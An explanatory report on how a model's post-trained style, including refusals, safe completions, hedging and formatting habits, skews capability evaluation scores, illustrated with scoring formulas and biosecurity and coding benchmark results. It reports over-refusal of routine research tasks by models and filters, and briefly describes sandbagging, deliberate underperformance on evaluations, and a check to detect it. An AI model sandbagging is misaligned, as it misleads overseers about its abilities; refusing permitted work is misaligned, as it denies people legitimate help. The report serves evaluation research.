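# How a Model's Trained Writing Style Can Distort Capability Evaluations

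## What post-training changes, and how style enters a score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades its answers and reports a score, usually the share of tasks solved. Developers and governments use these scores to compare models and, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks, to decide which safeguards a model needs. But a grader sees only what the model wrote, and post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, gives the model a settled way of writing. A model that declines a task, answers in outline or surrounds a correct answer with caveats can score lower than another model with the same knowledge. The problem is worst on open-ended tasks, which call for free text, a plan, a design or a series of actions, and is smaller on multiple-choice tests.

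### From base model to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how a base model and an assistant responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then ran on into scraps of web text about a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama 3.1 base model, answered in two tidy sentences that included his dates in office.

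Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In instruction tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to reproduce every token of those answers, so the model learns a courteous opening or a closing caveat as directly as it learns the facts.

Preference tuning works on whole answers. People, or other AI models, compare pairs of answers, and in the classic recipe a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Training then pushes the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style. It can also reward style at the expense of content, because any surface feature that tended to accompany the preferred answers can earn reward. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When they put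 "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, all five significantly preferred the one stated without doubt. (This sits awkwardly with the reputation of assistants for hedging. The caveats presumably come from elsewhere, such as the example answers or safety training.)

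Length is less predictable. In the same study, an older reward model favored padded answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalized them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier evidence that preference tuning can greatly amplify a slight preference for long answers in the data. A model's style therefore depends a good deal on whose data was used to train it.

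The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. When an answer is correct, training reinforces both the answer and the written working that led to it. This rewards style as well as content, because the program has to find the answer in the form it expects and the written working helps the model get the answer right. Lambert notes that base models trained this way on mathematics learn to write out full chains of reasoning and then score higher on reasoning tests.

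The combined effect on the text is large. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. This gap is evidence of a change in style, not a measure of quality, because a detector measures only how easily it can tell texts apart. The change also builds up in stages. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two small open model families and found that, on all ten prompts, short stories became more predictable from the base model to the instruction-tuned version, and again to the preference-tuned one.

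### Names for the manner of an answer

A style prior is a tendency, left by post-training, to answer in a certain manner unless the prompt overrides it. A model with a style prior might answer a casual question about sleep with headings and bullet points, and stop only when the user asks for a single sentence. A house register is the tone, vocabulary, format and structure typical of one developer's models. For example, every essay from one company's assistant might open by praising the question and close by offering further help. Some habits are shared across developers. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style in 13 models and found that all of them overused "However" at the start of sentences, by 332% on average. Instruction-tuned systems showed no less stylistic divergence, so some of it may arise before post-training.

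A hedge is a word, caveat or moderated number that expresses less certainty or commitment. For example, a model hedges when it forecasts 60% although its information supports 85%, or when it adds "results may vary" after a correct chemical yield.

A refusal is a response that declines the task, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A safe completion helps in part or in general terms and leaves out details judged risky. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI moved from refusals toward safe completions. They asked two of the company's models about the firing circuit for a firework. The older model, o3, gave full specifications but refused outright when asked for the same information more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

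The training rule behind GPT-5's answer multiplies two marks between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A fully detailed answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 scores 0 overall if its safety score is 0, while a general answer with 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety scores 0.5. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with alternatives. This rule deliberately steers the model toward saying less than it could on sensitive subjects, which makes it harder to measure what the model knows. Minor paraphrases can also flip a model's behavior, according to *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched versions of the same task.

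Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get a model to show the ability it has. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as improving prompts, giving the model access to a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which these techniques raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Underelicitation is the shortfall in measured ability when this work is poor or absent. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks from bare questions and 60% with a command line, the first figure understates its ability by at least 20 points. Style is only one cause of underelicitation and plays no part in this example. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites findings by METR, an evaluation organization, that the choice of elicitation method made more difference than the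 model version on certain agentic tasks.

### A score in three factors

A confound is something other than the quantity of interest that moves a measurement, so that its effect passes for a difference in that quantity. A history examination that takes marks off for handwriting has one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to identify the components of what they measure and to measure them separately. For a test where each task is simply solved or not, three components are enough:

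score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempts that are right × share of right answers the grader credits

Most readers take the score to be the middle factor. Refusals lower the first factor, and a grader who marks down a hedged or oddly formatted answer lowers the last.

Suppose a model faces 100 tasks. It refuses 20, attempts 80, and answers 60 of those correctly, but the grader credits only 54 of the 60. Its score is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54. A second model attempts every task, is right equally often, and receives credit for every right answer, so its score is 1.00 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.75. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the models' manner of responding. Removing the first model's refusals alone would raise its score to 0.675, and correcting the grader alone would raise it to 0.60. Those gains add up to 19.5 points rather than 21 because the factors multiply.

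The claim that the two models have the same ability rests on the assumption that the first would have done as well on the 20 tasks it refused as on the rest. If the refused tasks were harder and it would have solved only 8 of them, its score with full attempts and fair grading would be 0.68. Evaluators have to decide how to handle this uncertainty when they choose a rule for scoring refusals.

The last factor can fall well below 1 even when the grader is a computer program. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. These rejections show that a grader can greatly understate a model's ability, though politeness and hedging didn't cause them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro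 as a successor, and its *Separating signal from noise* examines that benchmark in a similar way.

The formula leaves out the credit that graders sometimes give to wrong answers. If the first model's grader also passed a tenth of its wrong attempts, the score would become 0.80 × (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.56, and a confident, well-organized style could raise that fraction. Partial credit makes the formula's factors even harder to separate. Many open-ended tasks are scored against a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points, often by a language model called an LLM judge. A safe completion that earns four points out of ten is neither a refusal nor a full attempt, and an evaluator can't tell from the total alone whether the model was unable to earn the other six points or withheld the content that would have earned them.

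Style can also make the attempt worse. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 1,500 logical reasoning questions and, without changing the questions, put them in a layout from Tülu 3's training on data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". The layout did not ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's answers shrank by 70% on average, often to a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a comparison model from another developer, barely changed. The layout had triggered a habit of answering briefly, and without written working Tülu 3 got more questions wrong. In the formula, this loss lowers the middle factor, where it looks the same as a lack of ability.

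### Habits left by blocks of training data

Murray and colleagues call the source of such habits "chunky post-training." Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior, and any incidental feature of a dataset can become a trigger for the behavior it teaches. Tülu 3 suits this kind of study because its makers have published all of its training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to push back on false premises, and roughly 250 of those prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied true inventions. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

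The researchers then trained further models with different amounts of this data. Removing the 250 examples, or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is good evidence that the training data caused the false denials. For commercial models, whose training data is secret, the evidence is more circumstantial. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers found such cases with a program that searches for failures, so their results show that the habits exist across many models but not how common they are in ordinary use. The failures were repeatable, though, since most of the habits still appeared in tens of percent of the responses when the team reworded the prompts.

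Later training does not reliably remove these habits. One of Tülu 3's mathematics training sets contains many prompts in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and many answers that use a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 has no access to that package and can invent its output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems made the model use the package 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. This pattern persisted through a final training stage that rewarded only correct mathematics.

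### What a model can do, will do, and how it does it

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement of these shifts. It sorts a model's behavior into three groups: what the model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default (whether it answers, how much it covers, how long and how formatted the answer is), and how it carries out instructions, including output formats, tools and long conversations. These groups correspond loosely to the three factors. Default willingness affects whether the model attempts a question, competence affects whether its answer is right, and a model that breaks the required format may lose credit for a correct answer.

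The team tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, on a subset of about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks. They trained each model further on legal or medical material mixed with general data, using instruction tuning, direct preference optimization (a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model), or one followed by the other. All seven were already assistants at the start, so the study measures the effect of additional post-training rather than the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

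Instruction tuning changed default behavior the most. The table shows the changes that Thede and colleagues report after instruction tuning on the legal mixture, relative to each family's starting point.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the relevant content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
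| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |

Llama and Gemma models also refused underspecified requests far more often, with compliance falling by 17.5% and 54.9% respectively. Preference tuning had milder effects throughout, and when it followed instruction tuning, it brought Llama's coverage from 14.1% below the starting point to 4.8% above it. Preference data is unlikely to restore lost knowledge so readily, which suggests that much of the missing content was still in the model. Ordinary tests can miss such changes altogether. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

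"Can" and "will" are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions, because benchmarks use particular prompts, which may not be ideal. Instruction tuning cut Llama's reasoning score by 8.2%, but it also made the models write out fewer reasoning steps. Part of the apparent loss of competence could therefore be the same effect that Murray and colleagues produced by changing the layout.

### Lost ability, sandbagging and contamination

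Real loss of ability is the hardest alternative to rule out. If post-training has damaged knowledge or skill, which it can, no change of prompt will restore the old performance, whereas the right instruction, examples or further training should overcome a style prior. Recovery is therefore strong evidence of a style effect, but failure to recover is weak evidence of loss, since the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. Some cases fall in between. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changes how models turn their internal representations into answers. On average, the answers became less sensitive to the distinctions under test, though not in every model or on every kind of text. Post-training can also add ability. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid little besides the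 post-training. He attributes much of that kind of gain to drawing out what the base model already held, but thinks this account fits heavy reinforcement learning less well.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. A style prior is not deliberate, and it should appear in ordinary use as much as in a test. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a check for sandbagging borrowed from clinical psychology. On forced-choice questions, someone who doesn't know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance implies that they know the answers and are avoiding them. The check has limits, since small models instructed to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

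Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, normally raises a score, whereas a style prior lowers it. But contamination can also involve style. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can inflate results. A model that has learned the layout a grader expects gains points for its style.

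## Refusals and partial answers in the score

When a model refuses a test question, the evaluator does not learn whether the model could have answered it. The evaluator must still either score the refusal or exclude the question, and that choice can change the model's overall score by more than the gap between one generation of models and the next.

### Three scoring rules

Let s be the raw score, meaning the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and let r be the share that it refused. Assume for now that every refusal scored zero. If the model would have got a share q of the refused questions right, its score with no refusals would have been

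full score = s + r × q

Nobody can observe q, so every scoring rule amounts to a guess about it.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Implied value of q |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | s | 0 |
| Exclude | s/(1 − r) | same accuracy as on the attempted questions |
| Count as right | s + r | 1 |

The model attempted a share 1 − r of the questions, so its accuracy on those was s/(1 − r). Substituting that accuracy for q gives s + r × s/(1 − r), which simplifies to s/(1 − r), as in the middle row. An evaluator who drops the refused questions is therefore assuming that the model would have done equally well on them, though the evaluator may think of this as making no guess.

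The model in the earlier example refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the rest. If the grader instead credits every right answer, the model scores 60% when refusals count as wrong, 75% when the evaluator excludes them and 80% when they count as right. The highest and lowest figures always differ by the refusal rate, r, and the full score lies between them. At a refusal rate of 2% the choice of rule barely matters, but at 90% the two limits are too far apart to be of much use. On a multiple-choice test the lower limit is also too low, because blind guessing among four options would get about a quarter of the refused questions right.

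Counting refusals as wrong is a reasonable way to measure what users of the product get. Counting them as right suits a safety evaluation, where the more serious mistake is to overlook a dangerous ability. Excluding them is meant to give the best estimate of ability, but the estimate is biased if the refused questions are harder or easier than the rest. The error is r × (a − q), where r is the share of questions refused, a is the accuracy on attempted questions, and q is the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks, solves 75% of the rest, and would have solved only 8 of those it refused, exclusion overstates its full score by 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.40), or 7 points. Exclusion seems likely to overstate ability on dangerous subjects, since safety training targets specialized, hazardous work, and questions about such work are probably harder on average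 than textbook ones.

### GPT-6 Astra on four biology tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model in September, gives raw and refusal-adjusted scores for four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The adjusted scores count refusals as correct. OpenAI uses these tests to help judge whether a model has "High" biological capability, meaning that it could significantly help novices create known threats. It compares each score with an indicative threshold based on the performance of human experts. The table's column for excluded refusals is calculated from the two published scores, assuming that refusals received no credit in the raw scores.

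| Test | Format | Refusals wrong (raw) | Refusals excluded | Refusals right (adjusted) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, select every true statement | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions, short answer | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions, four options | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
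| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions, short answer | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Only the result for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the laboratory bench and rarely write down, changes sides. On 60 questions, 63.33% is 38 right answers and 90.00% is 54, so Astra refused or only partly answered 16. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86.4%. To reach the threshold of 48 right answers, it would have needed 10 of the 16, a success rate of 62.5%. That is well below its accuracy on the questions it did answer, so the adjusted verdict is plausible. It is not certain, since blind guessing on the 16 would bring the expected total to only 42, or 70%. (These counts treat each question as having a single outcome. For two sibling models, OpenAI lists the metric on this test as the consensus of 32 attempts. If it scored Astra in the same way, some of the 16 may be questions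 that the model answered on some attempts.)

The rule does not change the other three verdicts. Astra is above the threshold on virology and TroubleshootingBench even if every refusal counts against it, and below the threshold on ProtocolQA even if every refusal counts in its favor.

Refusals can distort a score even on a multiple-choice test. Astra declined about 27% of the questions on the multiple-choice tacit knowledge test, which covers all five stages of creating a biological threat. It declined about 4% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which requires free-text fixes to commonly published laboratory protocols. Subject seems to have mattered more than format.

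The result for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, also depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI noted in its GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.4 had scored 65% on tacit knowledge without an adjustment and 83.8% with refusals counted as successes. Excluding the refusals would have put it at 80.0%, almost exactly on the threshold. The card's chart showed GPT-5.4 without the adjustment, so it looked far weaker than its successors, although the best adjusted score among the new models was only 84.1%. The Astra card's appendix lists GPT-6 Sol at 79.2% on this test, with no indication of how refusals were counted. If that is a raw score, a single refusal among the 60 questions would raise the adjusted score above the threshold.

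### How more refusals can raise a score

Counting refusals as right is also flawed, because refusing can raise a model's adjusted score but never lower it. The score goes up when the model refuses a question it would have got wrong and stays the same when it refuses one it would have got right. A model that refused everything would get 100%.

OpenAI reports this effect in Astra, which refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the four tests. It attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, not new ability. The effect is clearest on TroubleshootingBench, where Astra's raw score of 48.44% was almost identical to the 48.0% of the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its adjusted score was 63.46%. On virology, Astra scored 55.78% raw and 63.11% adjusted, compared with Sol's 55.5% on a slightly larger set of questions. OpenAI's separate tests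 of refusal behavior are consistent with this explanation. The share of safe responses to dual-use biology prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, rose from 91.1% for Sol to 97.0% for Astra.

Two models with the same raw score may still differ in ability. Astra declined about 15% of TroubleshootingBench questions but got as many right as Sol did. If Sol declined few, either Astra was more accurate on the questions it answered, or it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong anyway. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

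Outside results in the same card suggest that the change was modest and uneven. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra and excluded refused questions from its scores. Astra set a new high of 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test. But it scored about the same as Sol on a test about dangerous human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on a test of rare specialist knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%).

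### Exclusion when models answer different questions

Exclusion works best when every model refuses little, or when all models refuse the same questions. Neither condition held when SecureBio, which calls its exclusion rule "refusal-corrected" scoring, tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. The two models that scored higher were GPT-5.4, which refused 35%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%. Opus 4's score is based on less than a tenth of the test. The model may have known more than GPT-5.5, or the few questions it answered may have been easy. To alert readers, SecureBio's charts show models that refuse more than a quarter of a test in a fainter color and add a warning sign above 90%, but these markings don't correct the scores.

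The best evidence of the bias comes from *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, a set of 111 tasks that require an AI agent to interpret experimental data, mostly on viruses, bacteria and toxins. The team ran every task three times on each of 22 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Anthropic's Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness came first, at 50.3%, when refusals were excluded. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 42.3% and put xAI's Grok 4.6 first, at 44.1%. Opus 5 had refused 17% of its attempts, and Grok 4.6 less than 1%.

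Opus 4.8's results also differed between harnesses. With refusals excluded, it scored 100% in a harness called PI and 58% in Claude Code on the 13 tasks about how readily a pathogen spreads. Wang and colleagues trace the gap to tasks that ended in a refusal under PI but that the model attempted and failed under Claude Code. When refusals count as failures, the scores are 38% and 36%. Excluding refusals removed the harder tasks from the PI score and widened the gap from 2 points to 42.

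Wang and colleagues still exclude refusals from their main measure. They argue that a model can show ability only on tasks it attempts, that counting refusals as failures would penalize its safeguards, and that refusing is sometimes the right response to dual-use work. They also accept that the problem has no simple correction, because its size and direction vary between configurations. Counting refusals as failures left some configurations' scores unchanged and lowered others by as much as 14 points. Given that spread, a ranking under only one rule is weak evidence about which model is more able.

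Excluding refusals can also remove a whole kind of task from the score. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol matched or beat every other model on every step it attempted in a protein-design workflow, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Its skill at carrying out the later steps is poor evidence of how well it could have planned them.

### Answers that are only partly refusals

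All three formulas assume that every response is either a refusal, which receives no credit, or a real attempt, but a safe completion is neither. Evaluators can recognize a flat refusal by its wording, and on a multiple-choice test they can easily spot a response that selects no option. But on an open-ended test, a safe completion can look just like an answer from a model with only a general knowledge of the subject.

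OpenAI identifies refusals with probes, presumably classifiers trained for the purpose, and on the tacit knowledge test it counts safe completions as successes too. If the detector misses some of these responses, they are scored as wrong answers and the calculated upper limit is too low. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 open-ended questions right, plainly refuses 10, withholds the key detail on 8 and doesn't know the answer to the other 32. An evaluator who catches only the plain refusals will calculate an upper limit of 60% instead of 68%. A detector that is too sensitive will count some answers the model got wrong out of ignorance as successes, so the limit will be too high.

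SecureBio classifies a partial answer as a refusal if the model cites safety concerns, but models do not always cite them. In one manual test, GPT-5.4 explained that it was avoiding a response that would "meaningfully increase operational capability," while the pre-release GPT-5.5 simply suggested legitimate sources. A grader looking for a stated safety reason would count GPT-5.4's response as a refusal but might well miss GPT-5.5's.

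A response can also contain both a refusal and the answer. In one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a tool for the stated purpose, then named several of the correct tools as generally relevant. In another, it sometimes declined but kept working in the test environment and completed part or all of the task. Every run of the planning task contained a refusal, but the model earned points anyway.

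The simple formulas fail in such cases. Suppose a model refuses 4 of 10 tasks but includes a correct answer in 2 of those refusals, and solves 5 of the other 6 tasks. Its raw score is 70% and its refusal rate is 40%. Excluding refusals by formula gives 0.7/0.6, or 117%, and counting them all as correct gives 0.7 + 0.4, or 110%. The evaluator has to go back to the individual responses, which give 5 out of 6 (83%) with refusals excluded and an upper limit of 9 out of 10 (90%) with refusals counted as correct.

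SecureBio does work from individual responses. Its corrected score leaves out every run with a refusal statement, even if the run earned points. This avoids impossible percentages but discards some evidence of ability. For the planning task, it leaves no runs to score.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

Developers often screen prompts for dangerous topics with a classifier, a program separate from the model. This screening causes some missing answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer queries on some topics instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that classifiers flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Anthropic's own apps automatically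 sent them to Opus 4.8. Most evaluators used the API, the interface for other software, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. They could score the refusal as a failure or have Opus 4.8 try the question.

The formulas treat such a block the same as a refusal. But a refusal is part of the model's trained behavior, while a block on an incoming prompt depends on another program's settings and would happen no matter how the model had learned to answer.

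The testing company Vals AI used the fallback because Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that score includes answers from two models. Vals AI also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's GPQA score then fell to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th.

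If both figures come from the same run, they put limits on Fable 5's own accuracy. Opus 4.8, as the substitute, correctly answered 37.62% of all questions, which is the difference between the two scores. The classifier therefore diverted at least 37.62% of the questions, and at most the 44.44% that Fable 5 did not answer correctly itself. At most 62.38% of the questions reached Fable 5, and it answered 55.56% of the full set correctly, so its accuracy on the questions it received was at least 89%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the classifier, so 94th place does not show how much science the model knows.

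Averages over many tests can hide the effect. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. It included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, provides a fairer basis for comparison by separating the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. On the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. All three models seem to have faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have helped them all. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in the composite comparison, so these tasks don't appear to have been easier than the rest. This method can't show how Fable 5 would have done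 alone on the other tasks, but it prevents a model from gaining on its rivals by skipping hard ones.

The choice of rule mattered even more for the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, the test that blocks affected most, involved a fallback model. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with the fallback answers included and 10.69% (28 tasks) with those tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks that it handled alone, or 42%. Counting the other 195 as solved would raise the score on the whole test to 85%. The success rate on the tasks that involved a fallback model was 16% (32 of 195). The fallback models were weaker, but a gap that wide may also mean that the diverted tasks were harder, in which case 42% is too high an estimate for the whole test.

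LatchBio, the biology software company where Wang and colleagues work, ran Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks and found that refusals were "not random." Questions about pathogen biology nearly always led to a refusal, while work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice never did. The model answered only 7 of the 100 drug-research tasks in one benchmark. Outside biosecurity, most blocks came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. In those cases, the evaluator gets a partial answer because the block interrupted the model.

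Blocked questions are not necessarily the hardest or most dangerous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared routine research tasks with fictional ones that concealed a hazard, and most configurations refused the routine tasks more often. The company concluded that refusals followed surface wording, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion." For GPT-5.5, the API filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. If wording triggers blocks, some blocked questions may be easy, so excluding blocked questions could understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

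With the developer's help, an evaluator can switch off a classifier without changing the model. Removing the model's own refusals requires a different prompt or different training, as with a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter disabled. The model never refused on the virology test, but it still refused at high rates on most of the protein-design tasks.

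## Hedging and tone under graders and scoring rules

A model that attempts every question can still lose credit for correct answers because of how it words them, especially when the grader is an LLM judge. Forecasting is different because the answer is a probability, so caution changes the answer itself and the scoring rule penalizes it directly.

### Right answers with doubts attached

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced an influential early benchmark called EMBER. It uses 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o produced two more versions of each answer, one with a phrase of confidence ("I am confident that") and one with a phrase of doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). The phrases came from the 20 of each kind that language models used most, and human annotators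 edited the results to sound natural. Five judge models from OpenAI and Meta then graded every version with access to the reference answer.

Some judge models penalized hedging heavily, while others did so slightly or not at all. Llama 3 8B passed 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 47.8% when they were hedged. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama 3 70B's from 94.8% to 91.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. Human graders who marked 100 of the answers were right 87.3% of the time on the plain versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones, so people with an answer key could evidently ignore the hedge.

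In the benchmark's best-known result, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers won 58.6% of comparisons with GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, its share fell to 22.8%. The same judge had barely marked down hedged answers when it had a reference to check them against. Here it had no reference, and both answers could be right or both wrong, so tone could influence the outcome more. The test was also harsher than ordinary use, in which both models hedge some of their answers.

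Those judges are now several generations old, and newer ones do better on a similar test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 factual questions and rewrote the correct answers in uncertain language and the incorrect ones in assertive language ("It is definitively established that"). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The study gives no scores for the same pairs before the rewriting, but the phrasing can't have caused errors in more than about 8% of any judge's verdicts. Invented academic citations were far more damaging. When the wrong answer cited a fictitious study, Gemma's accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to chance.

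So when a strong judge can tell which answer is right, that answer rarely loses because of a hedge. Many open-ended tasks have no clear right answer, and the evidence on those tasks is less reassuring.

### Confident and hesitant versions of the same paper

Scientific papers are an example of work that a grader has to judge as a whole. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hesitant version of each, with instructions not to change the scientific content. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

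| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hesitant version rated higher | Same rating | Average ratings (confident / hesitant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

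All six models rated the confident versions higher, each by a statistically significant margin. The average differences were modest. GPT-5.5's was about a tenth of a point, while its ratings of an unchanged paper typically varied by about half a point between runs. But even a small shift can change the decision on a paper rated near the acceptance threshold. With the threshold at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hesitant one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Gemma 3 had a larger average difference but almost never changed its decision, because it rated nearly everything well above the threshold.

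Sonnet's ratings also agreed with human reviewers' ratings more closely than the reviewers' ratings agreed with one another (0.882 versus 0.835 on the study's measure of alignment). Evaluators often validate an LLM judge by checking its agreement with people, but in this study the judge that agreed most with people also had the strongest preference for confident prose.

The researchers next varied hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that add emphasis) separately, using three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' ratings. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, significant only for Sonnet, and adding boosters to the hesitant versions did not reliably raise ratings. Hedges therefore caused most of the drop in ratings. The comparison with the original papers supports this, since all six reviewers rated the hesitant versions below the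 originals but only two rated the confident versions above them.

Researchers in the same study also rewrote the papers with features typical of native or non-native English, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. To check that the rewrites were distinct enough to reveal a bias, the researchers told three reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Judges can evidently detect a feature of style without letting it affect their grades.

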